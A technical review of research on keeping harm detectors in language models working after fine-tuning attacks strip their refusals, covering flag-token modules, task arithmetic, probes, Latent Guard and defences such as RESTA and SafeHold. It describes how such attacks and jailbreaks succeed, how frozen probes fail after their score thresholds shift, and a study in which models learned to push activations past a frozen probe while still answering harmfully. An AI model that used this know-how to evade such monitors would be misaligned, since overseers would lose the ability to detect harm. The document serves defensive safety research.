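In the one published test, it largely could. Using Llama 3.2 3B, Xhonneux and colleagues stored the flag training in a LoRA module and kept it apart from the model. They then played the attacker, fine-tuning the original model on about 100 harmful examples with the data and settings of Qi and colleagues. Finally, they played the provider and attached the flag module to the damaged model. In each layer that both rounds of training change, the final weights are

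W = W₀ + U + kF

Here W₀ is the original weight matrix, U is the attacker's update, F is the flag module, and k is the number of times the provider attaches it.

### Why adding weights can work

The idea comes from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They define a task vector as the difference between a model's weights after and before fine-tuning:

τ = θ_after − θ_before

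Adding λτ to another model with the same architecture can give that model some of the same skill. The scaling factor λ corresponds to k above, and Ilharco and colleagues chose it by testing on held-out data. When they added the vectors for two image-recognition tasks to one model, it kept an average of 98.9% of the accuracy of two specialist models. When they added the vectors for all eight of their tasks, it kept 91.2%. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model, which cut the share of its outputs that were toxic from 4.8% to 0.8%. A random vector of the same size had no effect.

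Task vectors for different tasks are usually close to orthogonal, so they change the weights in nearly unrelated directions. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) argues that adding and subtracting these vectors requires a stronger condition, weight disentanglement, in which different directions in the weights control different tasks independently. Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors overlap most when the tasks are similar, such as two kinds of digit recognition. Flag training and harmful fine-tuning both act on harmful answers, so their updates may well overlap more than those for unrelated tasks.

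For a given input x, a layer's output is W₀x + Ux + kFx, so the flag module contributes kFx, exactly as it would have without the attack. But the attacker's update also changes the outputs of earlier layers, so the module in later layers receives activations unlike those it was trained on. A frozen probe has the same problem, and both depend on the attack leaving information about harm in roughly the same form.

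### What the test found

Xhonneux and colleagues used the same 159 harmful and 159 harmless prompts as in their jailbreak tests, again too few to establish a very low false alarm rate. Refusals still counted as detections. This time they plotted the detection rate against the false alarm rate at a range of thresholds.

Adding the flag's weights back let the damaged model predict the flag in harmful answers again. A module that always placed the flag at the first position did much worse, and attaching it several times didn't help. The difference between the two modules' losses could explain some of the gap. But a fixed flag can appear only at the first position, where harmful fine-tuning has to replace a refusal with agreement, and the attack may change the activations there more than anywhere else.

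These curves show what a provider could achieve with the best threshold, and the researchers drew them knowing which prompts were harmful. They tried different thresholds because they considered the attack so strong. The result therefore doesn't show that the 0.001 threshold they had used for Llama would still suit the damaged model. A provider could check for false alarms by running harmless prompts through a customer's model. To check detection, it would also need harmful answers from that model, or at least harmful text for the model to read.

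### Comparing the flag with a module that refuses

A LoRA module can store other kinds of safety training, so Xhonneux and colleagues repeated the test with continuous adversarial training (CAT). *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) introduced CAT as a way to train a model against jailbreaks with less compute. R2D2, an earlier method that searches for text strings that break the model, uses 299 times as much compute for training.

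CAT works on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. For each harmful prompt x, it spends ten steps looking for a small change δ to the prompt's embeddings that makes a harmful answer more likely. It then trains the model to refuse despite that change, by minimising

L = − log p(refusal | x + δ) + log p(harmful answer | x + δ) − log p(helpful answer | harmless prompt)

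The first term makes the refusal more likely, and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. The third keeps the model useful for ordinary requests, since a model trained only on the first two can learn to refuse everything. In the 2024 experiments, the refusal was always "Sorry, I can't do that", and a cutoff kept training from pushing either of the first two terms too far.

Attaching a CAT module after the harmful fine-tuning also restored a good deal of safety in Xhonneux and colleagues' experiments. But a model either refuses or doesn't, so each setting gives only one detection rate and one false alarm rate. With the flag, the same model gives a whole curve of these rates, so a provider can choose how many false alarms to accept.

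Attaching both the CAT and flag modules gave good protection while keeping the adjustable threshold, and Xhonneux and colleagues describe the two as complementary. Suppose the CAT model fails to refuse 30% of harmful requests and the flag misses 20% of harmful answers. If the failures are independent, only 6% get past both. But false alarms also add up, so if the two produce them on 3% and 2% of harmless requests, the combination does so on about 5%. A fair test would therefore compare the combination with a flag module alone, at a threshold that also gives 5% false alarms. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because the same attack damaged the model that both modules depend on.

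### Attaching a module twice

Attaching a module twice doubles its weight changes. If the model responded linearly, this would also double the module's effect on the flag's logit.

Suppose that after the attack, the flag's log-odds are −14 in all text, a probability of less than one in a million. Suppose too that one copy of the module adds 8 in harmful text and 1 in harmless text:

| Copies attached | Flag probability in harmful text | Flag probability in harmless text |
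|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000008 | 0.0000008 |
| 1 | 0.0025 | 0.000002 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.000006 |

In this invented case, the second copy is clearly worth adding, but real models aren't linear. The flag's training kept the model's predictions on harmless text close to the original's with one copy attached and no attacker's update. That training didn't limit what two copies do. If one copy's departure from linear behaviour is small, the departure with two copies is roughly four times as large, which could cause false alarms or worse answers.

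Adding a second copy of the CAT module changed the model's trade-off between safety and false alarms. Xhonneux and colleagues don't report a separate gain from a second copy of the randomly placed flag. Because k can be any number, not just one or two, a provider can pick its value on held-out data, as Ilharco and colleagues did for λ.

### What it costs an honest customer

A provider can't be sure which customers are attackers, so it would have to attach the flag module to every fine-tuned model. To see how this would affect an honest customer's model, Xhonneux and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B for one pass on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and then attached the module.

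| Model | GSM8K score |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 24.1% |
| After fine-tuning | 61.0% |
| After fine-tuning, one module | 62.2% |
| After fine-tuning, two modules | 59.4% |

Any reduction in score from adding the module is small compared with the 37 points the customer gained. The differences among the last three rows may be noise. Xhonneux and colleagues give an uncertainty of 0.1 points for each score, but GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, which implies a standard error of about 1.3 points at these scores. The second copy might therefore reduce the score slightly or not at all.

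The scoring was strict about answer format, so some of the 37 points may come from learning the format rather than getting better at mathematics. A customer's main problem could also be false alarms, which a mathematics score doesn't measure. School mathematics is an easy test for false alarms. A customer who trains a model on toxicology reports or security logs would have many harmless answers that resemble harmful ones, and the module might flag them because it learned what harmless text looks like from everyday Alpaca instructions.

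### What the experiment says about survival

The attacker fine-tuned the original Llama, which gives the unused token that serves as the flag almost no probability. Harmful fine-tuning lowers the flag's logit in proportion to the flag's current probability, so the attacker's update U contains almost nothing that suppresses the flag. If the flag had already been in the weights with a probability of 0.2 in harmful text, the same examples would have lowered its logit sharply from the first step.

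The experiment shows that an add-on kept away from the attack can still work on a damaged model, but not that a flag the model has learned survives further training. In their workshop abstract, Xhonneux and colleagues claim robustness to supervised fine-tuning attacks. This fairly describes a provider's system that keeps the add-on separate, but not a model released with the flag merged into its weights.

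Fine-tuning on about 100 harmful examples is enough to remove most refusals. The experiment shows that, at least in this model, it doesn't change the activations so much that the module stops working.

*Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) studies image generators trained not to produce certain content and then fine-tuned on new material. They were more likely to relearn the restricted content if the safety module stayed attached during fine-tuning than if it was detached first and put back afterwards. This is some evidence for keeping the flag module out of customers' training, although suppressing images is a different task from predicting a token.

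### Restoring refusals by the same method

Researchers have used weight addition more often to restore refusals than flags. In *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024) introduced RESTA, a method for models that ordinary fine-tuning had made less safe. They trained a safe model on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers, then subtracted the resulting weights from the original ones. They added the difference, a safety vector δ, to the less safe models at half strength. Across several test sets and fine-tuning tasks, RESTA reduced harmful answers from 18.6% to 5.1% in LoRA-tuned versions of Llama 2.

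RESTA is meant to cancel the damage from fine-tuning. If fine-tuning has moved the weights by −λδ, adding γδ leaves a shift of −(λ − γ)δ. The provider doesn't know λ, so it has to find a suitable γ by trial. *SafeMERGE* (2025), for example, tried values from 0.1 to 0.5 when replicating RESTA. Using a flag module is easier because it adds a new signal and doesn't need to match the size of the damage.

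Results can also vary a great deal between models. *LSSF* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) applied RESTA to models fine-tuned to sort news stories by topic. On Qwen2.5 7B, RESTA raised the refusal rate on harmful AdvBench requests from 9% to 99% without lowering accuracy. On Llama 3.1 8B, the refusal rate rose only from 4% to 51%, and accuracy fell from 86% to 69%. Zhou and colleagues may have tuned RESTA less carefully than their own competing method, which adds only the main components of the safety vector and reached 100% refusals with 85% accuracy on the same Llama model. Even so, RESTA's uneven results across the two models are a reason for caution about a flag experiment on Llama 3.2 3B alone.

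A safety signal saved from the original model can work better than one extracted from the fine-tuned model. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wrote a refusal direction into the weights of a Llama 2 model that had been fine-tuned on harmless medical data, then attacked it with GCG, an automated search for jailbreak strings. The direction from the original model cut the attack success rate from 31% to 4%, while the direction from the fine-tuned model cut it only to 25%.

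The layer also matters, because fine-tuning can change which layer researchers find the refusal direction in. When Chhabra and colleagues restored the original direction in its old layer, the attack still succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 4% when they used the new layer. A LoRA module can't adapt to such a change, since each part of it stays in the layer where it was trained. This could cause problems for a flag module after heavier fine-tuning than Xhonneux and colleagues tried.

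### Buffer-and-Reinforce

The method most similar to the flag experiment is Buffer-and-Reinforce, from *Jailbreak to Protect* (Ham, Jang and colleagues, 2026). The provider prepares two LoRA modules in advance. The first makes the model comply with harmful requests, and the provider attaches it while the customer's training runs. Because the model already complies, it learns little from harmful examples, and the customer's module learns mostly the benign task. After training, the provider removes the jailbreak module and adds the second, a safety module that restores refusals.

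Ham and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B with 1,000 customer examples, of which 10% were harmful and the rest came from GSM8K. They also tried the parts separately:

| What the provider did | Harmful answers | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.2% | 68.4% |
| Added the safety module afterwards | 9.6% | 67.3% |
| Attached the jailbreak module during training | 18.0% | 75.4% |
| Did both | 4.7% | 74.0% |
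| Did both, and reduced the overlap between modules | 8.4% | 77.5% |

The second row closely resembles the flag experiment. Fine-tuning on about 100 harmful examples damaged an unprotected model, and the provider added a module afterwards. The resulting model was safer than the original, which gave harmful answers 19.2% of the time before any fine-tuning. This result, from a different research group and a larger model, is good evidence that a stored module can work on a damaged model.

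The safety module had an advantage, however, because Ham and colleagues trained it with the jailbreak module attached, so it learned to restore refusals in a model that had already lost them. Xhonneux and colleagues trained the flag module on an intact model. Training the flag module on deliberately damaged copies of that model as well might make it more reliable.

The way Ham and colleagues merge modules may help too. Their formula averages the customer's module and the safety module instead of adding them at full strength:

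W = W₀ + ½(U + R)

Here, R is the safety module. Averaging halves the attacker's update along with everything else the customer taught the model. If Ham and colleagues also used averaging for the second row, some of the improvement comes from weakening the attack. In the flag experiment, U stayed at full strength.

The method for reducing overlap removes the parts of the safety module that would interfere with the customer's module. It helped when the jailbreak module had been attached during training. Without the jailbreak module, it made the results worse, with 21.8% harmful answers and a GSM8K score of 56.6%. Ham and colleagues explain that the customer's module then contained harmful changes, which the method preserved as if they were part of the honest task. This suggests that harmful fine-tuning and safety training change some of the same directions in the weights. Simply adding a flag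 module leaves any such overlap in place, and whether the overlap weakens the flag depends on how much of the module's effect it cancels.

The full method also reduced harmful answers from 73.9% to 8.8% when the training data contained a hidden trigger phrase. Against jailbreak prompts used after the fine-tuning, it reduced them from 74.7% to 3.1% for GCG, but only from 68.4% to 27% for PAIR, which keeps rewriting the request. An attacker can also combine fine-tuning with a jailbreak against a flag, but the flag experiment tested only fine-tuning.

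Adding the weights back takes little compute. Preparing both modules took about 30 minutes on one GPU, and merging took 15 seconds per customer. Ham and colleagues tested models of 4 to 13 billion parameters and say that larger, more robust models may need stronger jailbreak training. There are no results for the flag module on models above 3 billion parameters.

### What if the attacker expects the module?

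The attacker in the flag experiment used a standard dataset that Qi and colleagues compiled before the red flag token existed, so it wasn't designed to defeat the token. Work on restoring refusals often assumes, similarly, that the attacker doesn't plan around the defense. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) repairs LoRA modules downloaded from third parties. Its threat model includes publishers who remove refusals on purpose, but it assumes they don't plan around the repair.

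If an attacker could train with the flag module attached, they would recover the gradient that the experiment left out, and training could make U cancel F. The provider can prevent this by keeping the module private and attaching it only after training ends. A customer who can only upload examples would then have to see which answers the provider withholds and try different training data. Nobody appears to have measured how many attempts that would take. It is also an open question whether the flag would still work after training on many thousands of examples, which may change the activations far more than 100 examples do, even if the customer is not trying to defeat the flag.

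All of this requires the provider to hold the weights and run the model, because someone who has downloaded the model can leave the module off. The provider can add F in the same way if the customer fine-tuned all the weights instead of using LoRA, as long as the architecture hasn't changed.

A provider that holds all the parts can also leave out the customer's update when checking. The customer's model writes the answer, then the provider runs the original model with the flag module on the text to get the flag's probability. The customer's training can't damage that copy, but the provider has to process every answer twice. The undamaged copy might also fail to decode an answer disguised in a way that only the customer's model has learned. Attaching the module to the customer's own model avoids both problems but relies on weights that an attacker has changed.

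## Does a model still recognise harm after its refusals have been trained away?

In most tests so far, models still recognise harm after their refusals have been trained away, at least when the harm is in the request. Three research groups fine-tuned chat models on harmful examples until their refusals failed, and each time the models' activations still separated harmful requests from harmless ones. Detectors built before the attack performed worse, because their scores had often shifted, so the old threshold no longer fit. Adding a flag's weights back after an attack can work only if the model still holds the information the flag relies on, and the provider then needs a threshold that fits the attacked model.

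### Harmfulness and refusal as separate directions

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested the common assumption that the direction in a model's activations that controls refusal also represents harm. In Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, they compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt. A few markers between these two tokens signal that an answer should start. Without the markers, Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 96% to 58.9%, and Qwen2's from 98% to 81.3%.

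The most useful cases were harmful requests the models mistakenly accepted and harmless ones they mistakenly refused. Llama 3, for example, refused to explain how to "strangle" options, which is a trading strategy. The activations at the end of the request mostly grouped by whether the request was harmful, so those for an accepted harmful request resembled those for other harmful requests. The activations at the end of the prompt grouped by whether the model was about to refuse.

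Zhao and colleagues computed a harm direction by taking the average activations at the end of harmful requests and subtracting the average at the end of harmless ones. They computed a refusal direction the same way from refused and accepted requests, but used activations at the end of the whole prompt. On Llama 2, the two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1.

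Zhao and colleagues tested each direction by steering, which means adding it to the model's activations as it runs. On Llama 3, steering along the harm direction made the model refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, and steering along the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. Because both directions caused refusals, refusals alone couldn't show that their effects differ. The researchers therefore added a question after each request, asking whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. For a harmless request, the right answer is "No", which is also how a refusal might begin. Steering along the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

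Steering gives better evidence than a probe can, because it shows that the harm direction affects what the model says about harm. The comparison with the refusal direction wasn't perfectly even, though. Zhao and colleagues applied the harm direction only to the tokens before the question, but they applied the refusal direction to every token. The refusal direction had almost no effect unless they did this.

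Later work found a similar separation between harm and refusal in other settings. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.16 between the harm and refusal directions in OpenAI's GPT-OSS. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), directions taken from the end of the request separated harmful from harmless conversations better than refusal-related directions did in most settings.

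The separation also depends on the layer. Chua and colleagues found that the two directions in Llama 3.1 8B were tightly coupled in the middle layers and furthest apart in the late ones. An attack on refusal could therefore damage the harm signal in some layers but not others. That might help explain why the flag still worked after refusal was ablated on Llama but not on Mistral or Phi-3.5, although nobody has checked this for the flag.

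### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues turned the harm signal into a detector called Latent Guard. It compares a request's activations with two reference points, the average activations on 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. The harm score is

Δ = (1/L) Σ [cos(hₗ, μₗ harmful) − cos(hₗ, μₗ harmless)]

Here hₗ is layer l's activation at the end of the request, each μₗ is one of the averages, and the sum runs over all L layers. Latent Guard labels a request harmful if Δ is above zero. It needs no second model and computes the score before the answer begins.

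The table compares the accuracy of Latent Guard, given first in each cell, with that of the guard model Llama Guard 3. The jailbreaks had all succeeded against the model in question.

| Requests | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks with an optimised suffix | 100% / 100% | 91.0% / 99.2% | 100% / 97.8% |
| Jailbreaks by persuasion | 41.6% / 0% | 65.0% / 6.8% | 75.0% / 17.8% |
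| Jailbreaks with a template | 100% / 76.0% | 100% / 50.0% | 53.5% / 91.4% |
| Harmful requests the model accepted | 93.9% / 45.5% | 59.3% / 37.3% | 54.6% / 59.4% |
| Harmless requests the model refused | 100% / 84.4% | 78.5% / 50.0% | 91.6% / 50.0% |

Latent Guard usually did better, but it still missed at least a quarter of the persuasion attacks on every model. Some of those prompts had negative harm scores. Persuasion can apparently change how the model represents the request, whereas many other jailbreaks suppress refusal and leave the harm score high.

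It did much worse on text from other sources. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, the Qwen2 version detected between 20% and 51% of harmful texts, depending on the category. Adding a few examples of the relevant kind, such as 50 sexual texts, raised that to between 83% and 95%. One reason may be that models represent different harms differently. In Qwen2, the harm direction for hate and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the directions for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal direction. A detector or flag trained on a few kinds of harm may therefore miss others, even if nobody has attacked the model.

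### The harm score after harmful fine-tuning

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 50 to 400 harmful requests with compliant answers. The models began to accept harmful requests that weren't in the training data, but the average harm score on those requests hardly changed, even with 400 examples. They conclude that Latent Guard would still detect these requests.

The test leaves some doubt about how far that holds. Zhao and colleagues obtained compliant answers by steering the models away from refusing, so the models were trained on their own writing, which may disturb their activations less than training on someone else's. They also plotted scores only for harmful requests, so the plot wouldn't show whether harmless requests had begun to score higher too, which would make Latent Guard raise more false alarms. Nor do they specify whether the reference averages came from the original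 model or the attacked one. If they came from the original, the result would suggest that a detector already in service keeps working after the attack; otherwise, it would show only that a provider could build a new one.

The attacked models had also kept some of what they needed in order to refuse requests. Zhao and colleagues computed a new direction by comparing harmful requests that the attacked model now accepted with harmless ones. Steering the model along this direction still made it refuse harmless requests, though the effect weakened slightly as the dose grew.

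### Refitted probes after 300 examples

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) used a stronger attack and measured its success directly in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*. Before proposing a defence called SafeHold, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B on 300 harmful examples. Attacks then succeeded on 98.5%, 97.0% and 97.5% of a set of harmful cybersecurity requests, respectively.

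They then fitted new probes to each layer of each model, before and after the attack, using 300 harmful and 300 harmless cybersecurity requests. They applied each probe at the end of the prompt and tested it only on requests it had not been trained on. In the late layers of the attacked models, the AUROC stayed above 0.97, and the curves from before and after the attack were nearly identical.

The models complied almost every time, even though their activations still held nearly all the information a detector would need. Tian and colleagues point out that this doesn't show the original safety mechanism is unchanged, because they trained separate probes for each version.

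### Frozen probes on six models

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested frozen probes in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*. They fine-tuned six chat models from the Llama, OLMo, Qwen and Yi families, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on 5 to 100 harmful examples. At 100 examples, the models' refusal rates on AdvBench fell from over 90% to between 0% and 6%.

Before each attack, Lee and colleagues fitted probes at four depths to distinguish 200 harmful from 200 harmless requests, all from the same dataset. They then applied the unchanged probes to the attacked model. At the highest dose, the AUROC ranged from 0.750 to 0.995 across 72 cases (four depths, three training runs and six models), so the old probes usually still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones.

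Accuracy at the old threshold was much worse. It was at most 0.60 in 49 of the 72 cases, where guessing would give 0.50. Accuracy tended to be lower when the scores had moved further (rank correlation −0.80).

These AUROCs are somewhat inflated, because Lee and colleagues tested the frozen probes on the same 400 requests they had fitted them on. In a separate test on Llama 3.1 8B with new requests, the AUROC was between 0.824 and 0.942.

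### How a detector can rank well and catch almost nothing

Suppose a probe gives harmful requests an average score of 2 and harmless ones an average of −2, both with a bell-shaped spread of 1. With a threshold of 0, it catches about 98% of harmful requests and raises false alarms on about 2% of harmless ones. Now suppose the attack lowers every score by 4:

| | Harmful average | Harmless average | AUROC | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
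|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack, threshold 0 | 2 | −2 | 0.998 | 98% | 2% |
| After the attack, threshold 0 | −2 | −6 | 0.998 | 2% | Almost 0% |
| After the attack, threshold −4 | −2 | −6 | 0.998 | 98% | 2% |

The probe still ranks the examples in the same order, so its AUROC is unchanged, but at the old threshold it now classifies nearly all of them as harmless. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, its accuracy is about 51%, close to the worst cases that Lee and colleagues found.

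A shift like this needs only a simple change in the activations. A probe's score is w·h + b, where h is the activation, w holds the probe's weights and b is a constant. If fine-tuning adds the same vector c to the activations on every request, the new score is

w·(h + c) + b = (w·h + b) + w·c

Every score moves by w·c. Harmful fine-tuning trains the model to start its answers by agreeing, which could plausibly push the activations in the same direction for every request.

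The token position a probe reads may also matter. Zhao and colleagues read the end of the request, where they found mostly harm information, and their score barely moved. Lee and colleagues read the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found mostly refusal information. The original model refuses harmful requests, so a probe fitted to it at the last token would probably use both the harm and refusal signals. If training then removed the refusal signal, harmful requests would score lower. No experiment has compared the two positions under the same attack, and the studies also differ in their models and data.

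Rotation is a smaller problem than a shift. If the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests turns by 30 degrees and nothing else changes, a frozen probe keeps cos 30°, or 87%, of the gap between its average scores for the two kinds of request. In the example above, the gap would fall from 4 to about 3.5 and the AUROC from 0.998 to 0.993.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, measured rotations of this size after heavier training than most attacks use. He trained probes on four base models, which had not yet been trained to chat, then applied the probes to later versions, including some trained on 800,000 answers curated with a stronger model. The direction had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUROC changed by no more than 0.027 on the main test. None of that training was harmful fine-tuning, but the results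 show that a frozen probe can keep working after large changes to a model.

### Moving the threshold with harmless requests

A provider can run harmless requests through a customer's model without knowing what the customer trained it on. Lee and colleagues used 100 harmless requests to set a new threshold for the probe, so that 5% of them would score above it. In the shifted example, that threshold would be about −4.4, and the probe would catch 99% of harmful requests.

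Real results were much less consistent. On four of the models, accuracy after recalibration ranged from 0.45 to 0.97. The test used 200 harmful and 100 harmless requests, so labelling everything harmful would give an accuracy of 0.67, and labelling everything harmless would give 0.33. In several cases, accuracy at the old threshold had been 0.33 or 0.34, which suggests that the attack had pushed almost every request's score below that threshold. Recalibration raised accuracy in many cases but lowered it in some, including four of the twelve for Llama.

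On OLMo 2 7B, recalibrated accuracy was 0.96 to 0.97 at the shallowest of the four layers and 0.63 to 0.70 at the deepest. Llama also did better at the shallower layers.

On new requests to Llama, recalibration raised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on harmful and harmless requests, from 0.602 to 0.713. The false alarm rate was between 4% and 9%, so the recalibrated probes must have caught only about half of the harmful requests. A shift in the scores can't fully explain this, because a new threshold would correct for it. The attack, or the move to new requests, must also have left the scores of harmful and harmless requests closer together relative to their spread. For example, if the two averages are 1.5 apart and each group has a spread of 1, the AUROC is still 0.86, but a threshold with 5% false alarms catches 44% of harmful requests.

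Even a 5% false-alarm rate is far too high for ordinary traffic, and a stricter threshold would miss more harm. Recalibration can also reduce accuracy when no attack has taken place. Balanced accuracy fell by 0.5 to 6.3 percentage points when Lee and colleagues recalibrated the probes on a model that they had fine-tuned on harmless data.

The flag token's low threshold gives it some protection against attacks that lower its probability. If an attack lowers the flag's log-odds by 4 in harmful text, a flag probability of 0.2 falls to about 0.005, which is still above Llama's threshold of 0.001. A probability of 0.01 falls to about 0.0002, which is below the threshold, so the harmful text is missed.

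### Is it harm, or only the topic?

A probe can separate harmful from harmless requests without representing harm. If one set is about weapons and the other about cooking, it can separate them by subject alone. Lee and colleagues found that a classifier using only word counts reached an AUROC of 0.992 when the harmful requests came from AdvBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a common pairing in this research. On the more closely matched requests in their main test, the word-count classifier scored 0.834 to 0.846. The frozen probes scored above that range in 67 of the 72 cases, though prior exposure to the test requests helped them. On new requests, the lowest probe score (0.824) was barely above the word-count score (0.813).

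Lee and colleagues conclude that the ability to separate harmful from harmless requests comes from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. They fitted new probes on three base models that had no safety training, and the AUROC was 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for the chat versions. Later training did improve the separation. In Llama at one depth, the AUROC rose from 0.944 to 0.972, which halves the share of harmful-harmless pairs that the probe ranks in the wrong order.

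This is partly reassuring for a provider. What a model has learned from a huge amount of text is probably hard to remove with 100 or even 400 examples. An attacker also has little reason to try, since the model needs the same knowledge to answer harmful requests well. But a detector that relies on this knowledge may confuse a sensitive subject with harmful intent.

Tsatsos's experiments suggest that probes respond to both harm and alarming vocabulary. He trained them on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which alarming words appear in both harmful and harmless requests, such as questions about killing a person and killing a computer process. The probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of the best text-only classifier, so they were using more than vocabulary. On prompts from other sources, the difference shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts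 that sounded harmful.

A flag trained on HarmBench answers and everyday Alpaca instructions could also learn to respond mainly to subject matter. If so, it may survive harmful fine-tuning very well but still raise many false alarms.

### Requests and answers

The three fine-tuning studies applied their probes only to requests, whereas a flag has to be based on what the model writes. A request and its response are often both harmful or both harmless, but not always. A model may respond to a harmful request with a refusal, an evasive answer or full instructions, and a detector applied only to the request gives the same score in each case.

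Tian and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder on harmful cybersecurity examples and then gave it 110 harmful requests. For 32 of these, the model had at least a 90% probability of opening with a refusal, but in 22 of those cases it went on to write harmful content anyway. A probe on the request can't distinguish those 22 cases from the other ten, but a flag could if it still responded to the harmful part of the answer.

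Information about harm may also be available while the model writes its answer. Chua and colleagues suspected that this information might persist after a jailbreak had bypassed refusal, and they computed harm directions from the tokens of answers as well as requests. However, their results cover only models before harmful fine-tuning, and none of the three fine-tuning studies measured how well a probe trained before fine-tuning detects harm in the attacked model's answers.

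*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a related experiment in which probes did score answers. To make models safer, the researchers trained them to lower a probe's harm score. They started with a version of Llama 3 8B without its refusals and a Mistral model that had never learned to refuse. When the probe stayed frozen, the models quickly learned to move their activations past its threshold and kept giving harmful answers. When the researchers kept refitting the probe during training, the answers became much less harmful, and a new probe could still separate harmful from harmless text afterwards.

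The frozen version amounts to a deliberate threshold shift. It required sending gradients through the probe, which a customer who can only upload examples can't do.

### Removing harmful generation without removing recognition

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, approached the question from the opposite side. They took away a model's ability to write harmful answers and checked whether it could still recognise harmful requests. Their method gives each weight W a score,

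I(W) = W × ∂L/∂W

where L is the loss on a harmful answer, so a lower L means the model is more likely to write it. Setting W to zero changes L by about −I(W). If a weight is 0.5 and its gradient is −0.2, the score is −0.1, and removing the weight makes the harmful answer less likely. Orgad and colleagues removed the weights with the most negative scores, except those that mattered for harmless instructions.

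The researchers removed only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. On Llama 3.1 8B with pre-filled response openings, the average harmfulness score fell from 0.55 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing weights found using one kind of harm, such as malware, also reduced other kinds, such as hate speech.

Orgad and colleagues tested recognition by asking the models whether each request was harmful, yes or no. They also removed weights that support refusal, using two methods, one of which removed about 2,600 times as many weights as the other, which removed relatively few. The table shows how often each model answered yes.

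| Weights removed | Llama 3.1 8B, harmful requests | Llama 3.1 8B, harmless requests | Qwen2.5 14B, harmful requests | Qwen2.5 14B, harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 2% | 99% | 0% |
| Harmful generation | 100% | 32% | 90% | 8% |
| Refusal, few weights | 99% | 39% | 63% | 0% |
| Refusal, many weights | 99% | 63% | 18% | 12% |

After Orgad and colleagues removed harmful generation from Llama and Qwen, both models still recognised most harmful requests and could usually explain what was wrong with them. The paper describes recognition as largely intact, which is fair compared with the collapse in harmful writing. But Llama's false alarm rate rose from 2% to 32%, which would be too high for it to be useful as a detector. The models had also become so cautious that Qwen declined to answer 91% of the yes-or-no questions, so the researchers supplied a neutral opening to get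 an answer.

Removing refusal weights is closer to what a harmful fine-tuning attack does, and the results are less encouraging. With many of these weights removed, Qwen answered yes for only 18% of harmful requests. Some of its explanations were fluent but made no sense. It objected to a request about pirating software because the phrase was ambiguous, and to one about building a botnet because the work would take time and money.

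These failures don't contradict the probe results. A probe reads information about harm directly from the activations, while a yes-or-no answer also requires the model to turn that information into the right word. A flag token requires the same step, so an attack could make the flag unreliable even if the information survives. Still, deleting weights damages a model differently from fine-tuning. An attacker's fine-tuning examples train the model to comply, but they don't reward wrong answers about whether a request is harmful.

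Orgad and colleagues also tried to remove the models' yes-or-no judgement of whether a request is harmful. Qwen stopped calling any harmful request harmful, while its score on a set of trivia questions fell only from 69% to 66%. In Llama, every attempt that removed the judgement also ruined the model's ability to write coherent text. Recognition of harm may therefore be tied more closely to other abilities in some models than in others, and the chance that a flag built on it survives may also vary.

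## What keeps detection working through hostile fine-tuning?

A provider that runs the fine-tuning itself can try to preserve the flag by adding its own examples to the training, keeping some of the model's outputs from changing, restricting which weights may change, or editing the weights afterwards. A developer who releases a model's weights can do none of this and has to build in any protection before release. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences in much the same way, by whether they act before, during or after fine-tuning. Researchers have tested these defences mainly on refusals. Nobody appears to have tested any of them on a flag token, so we can only infer how well they would protect one.

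### SafeHold: training on refusals alongside the customer's data

Tian and colleagues propose SafeHold, a defence for a provider whose customers upload training examples that may all be harmful. Before training, the provider chooses eight harmful prompts and writes one refusal for all of them. It also records q, the original model's probabilities for the first token of its answer to each prompt. Tian and colleagues drew the eight prompts at random from the first 30 in AdvBench and used the same ones for every model.

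Each training update then combines three losses. One is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the customer's example. Another, called anchoring, measures how far the model's first-token probabilities p have moved from q. The last is the average of −log p over every token of the refusal, given the prompt and the refusal so far. The provider makes one update using their weighted sum:

L = L_customer + 0.6 · KL(p | q) + 1.0 · L_refusal

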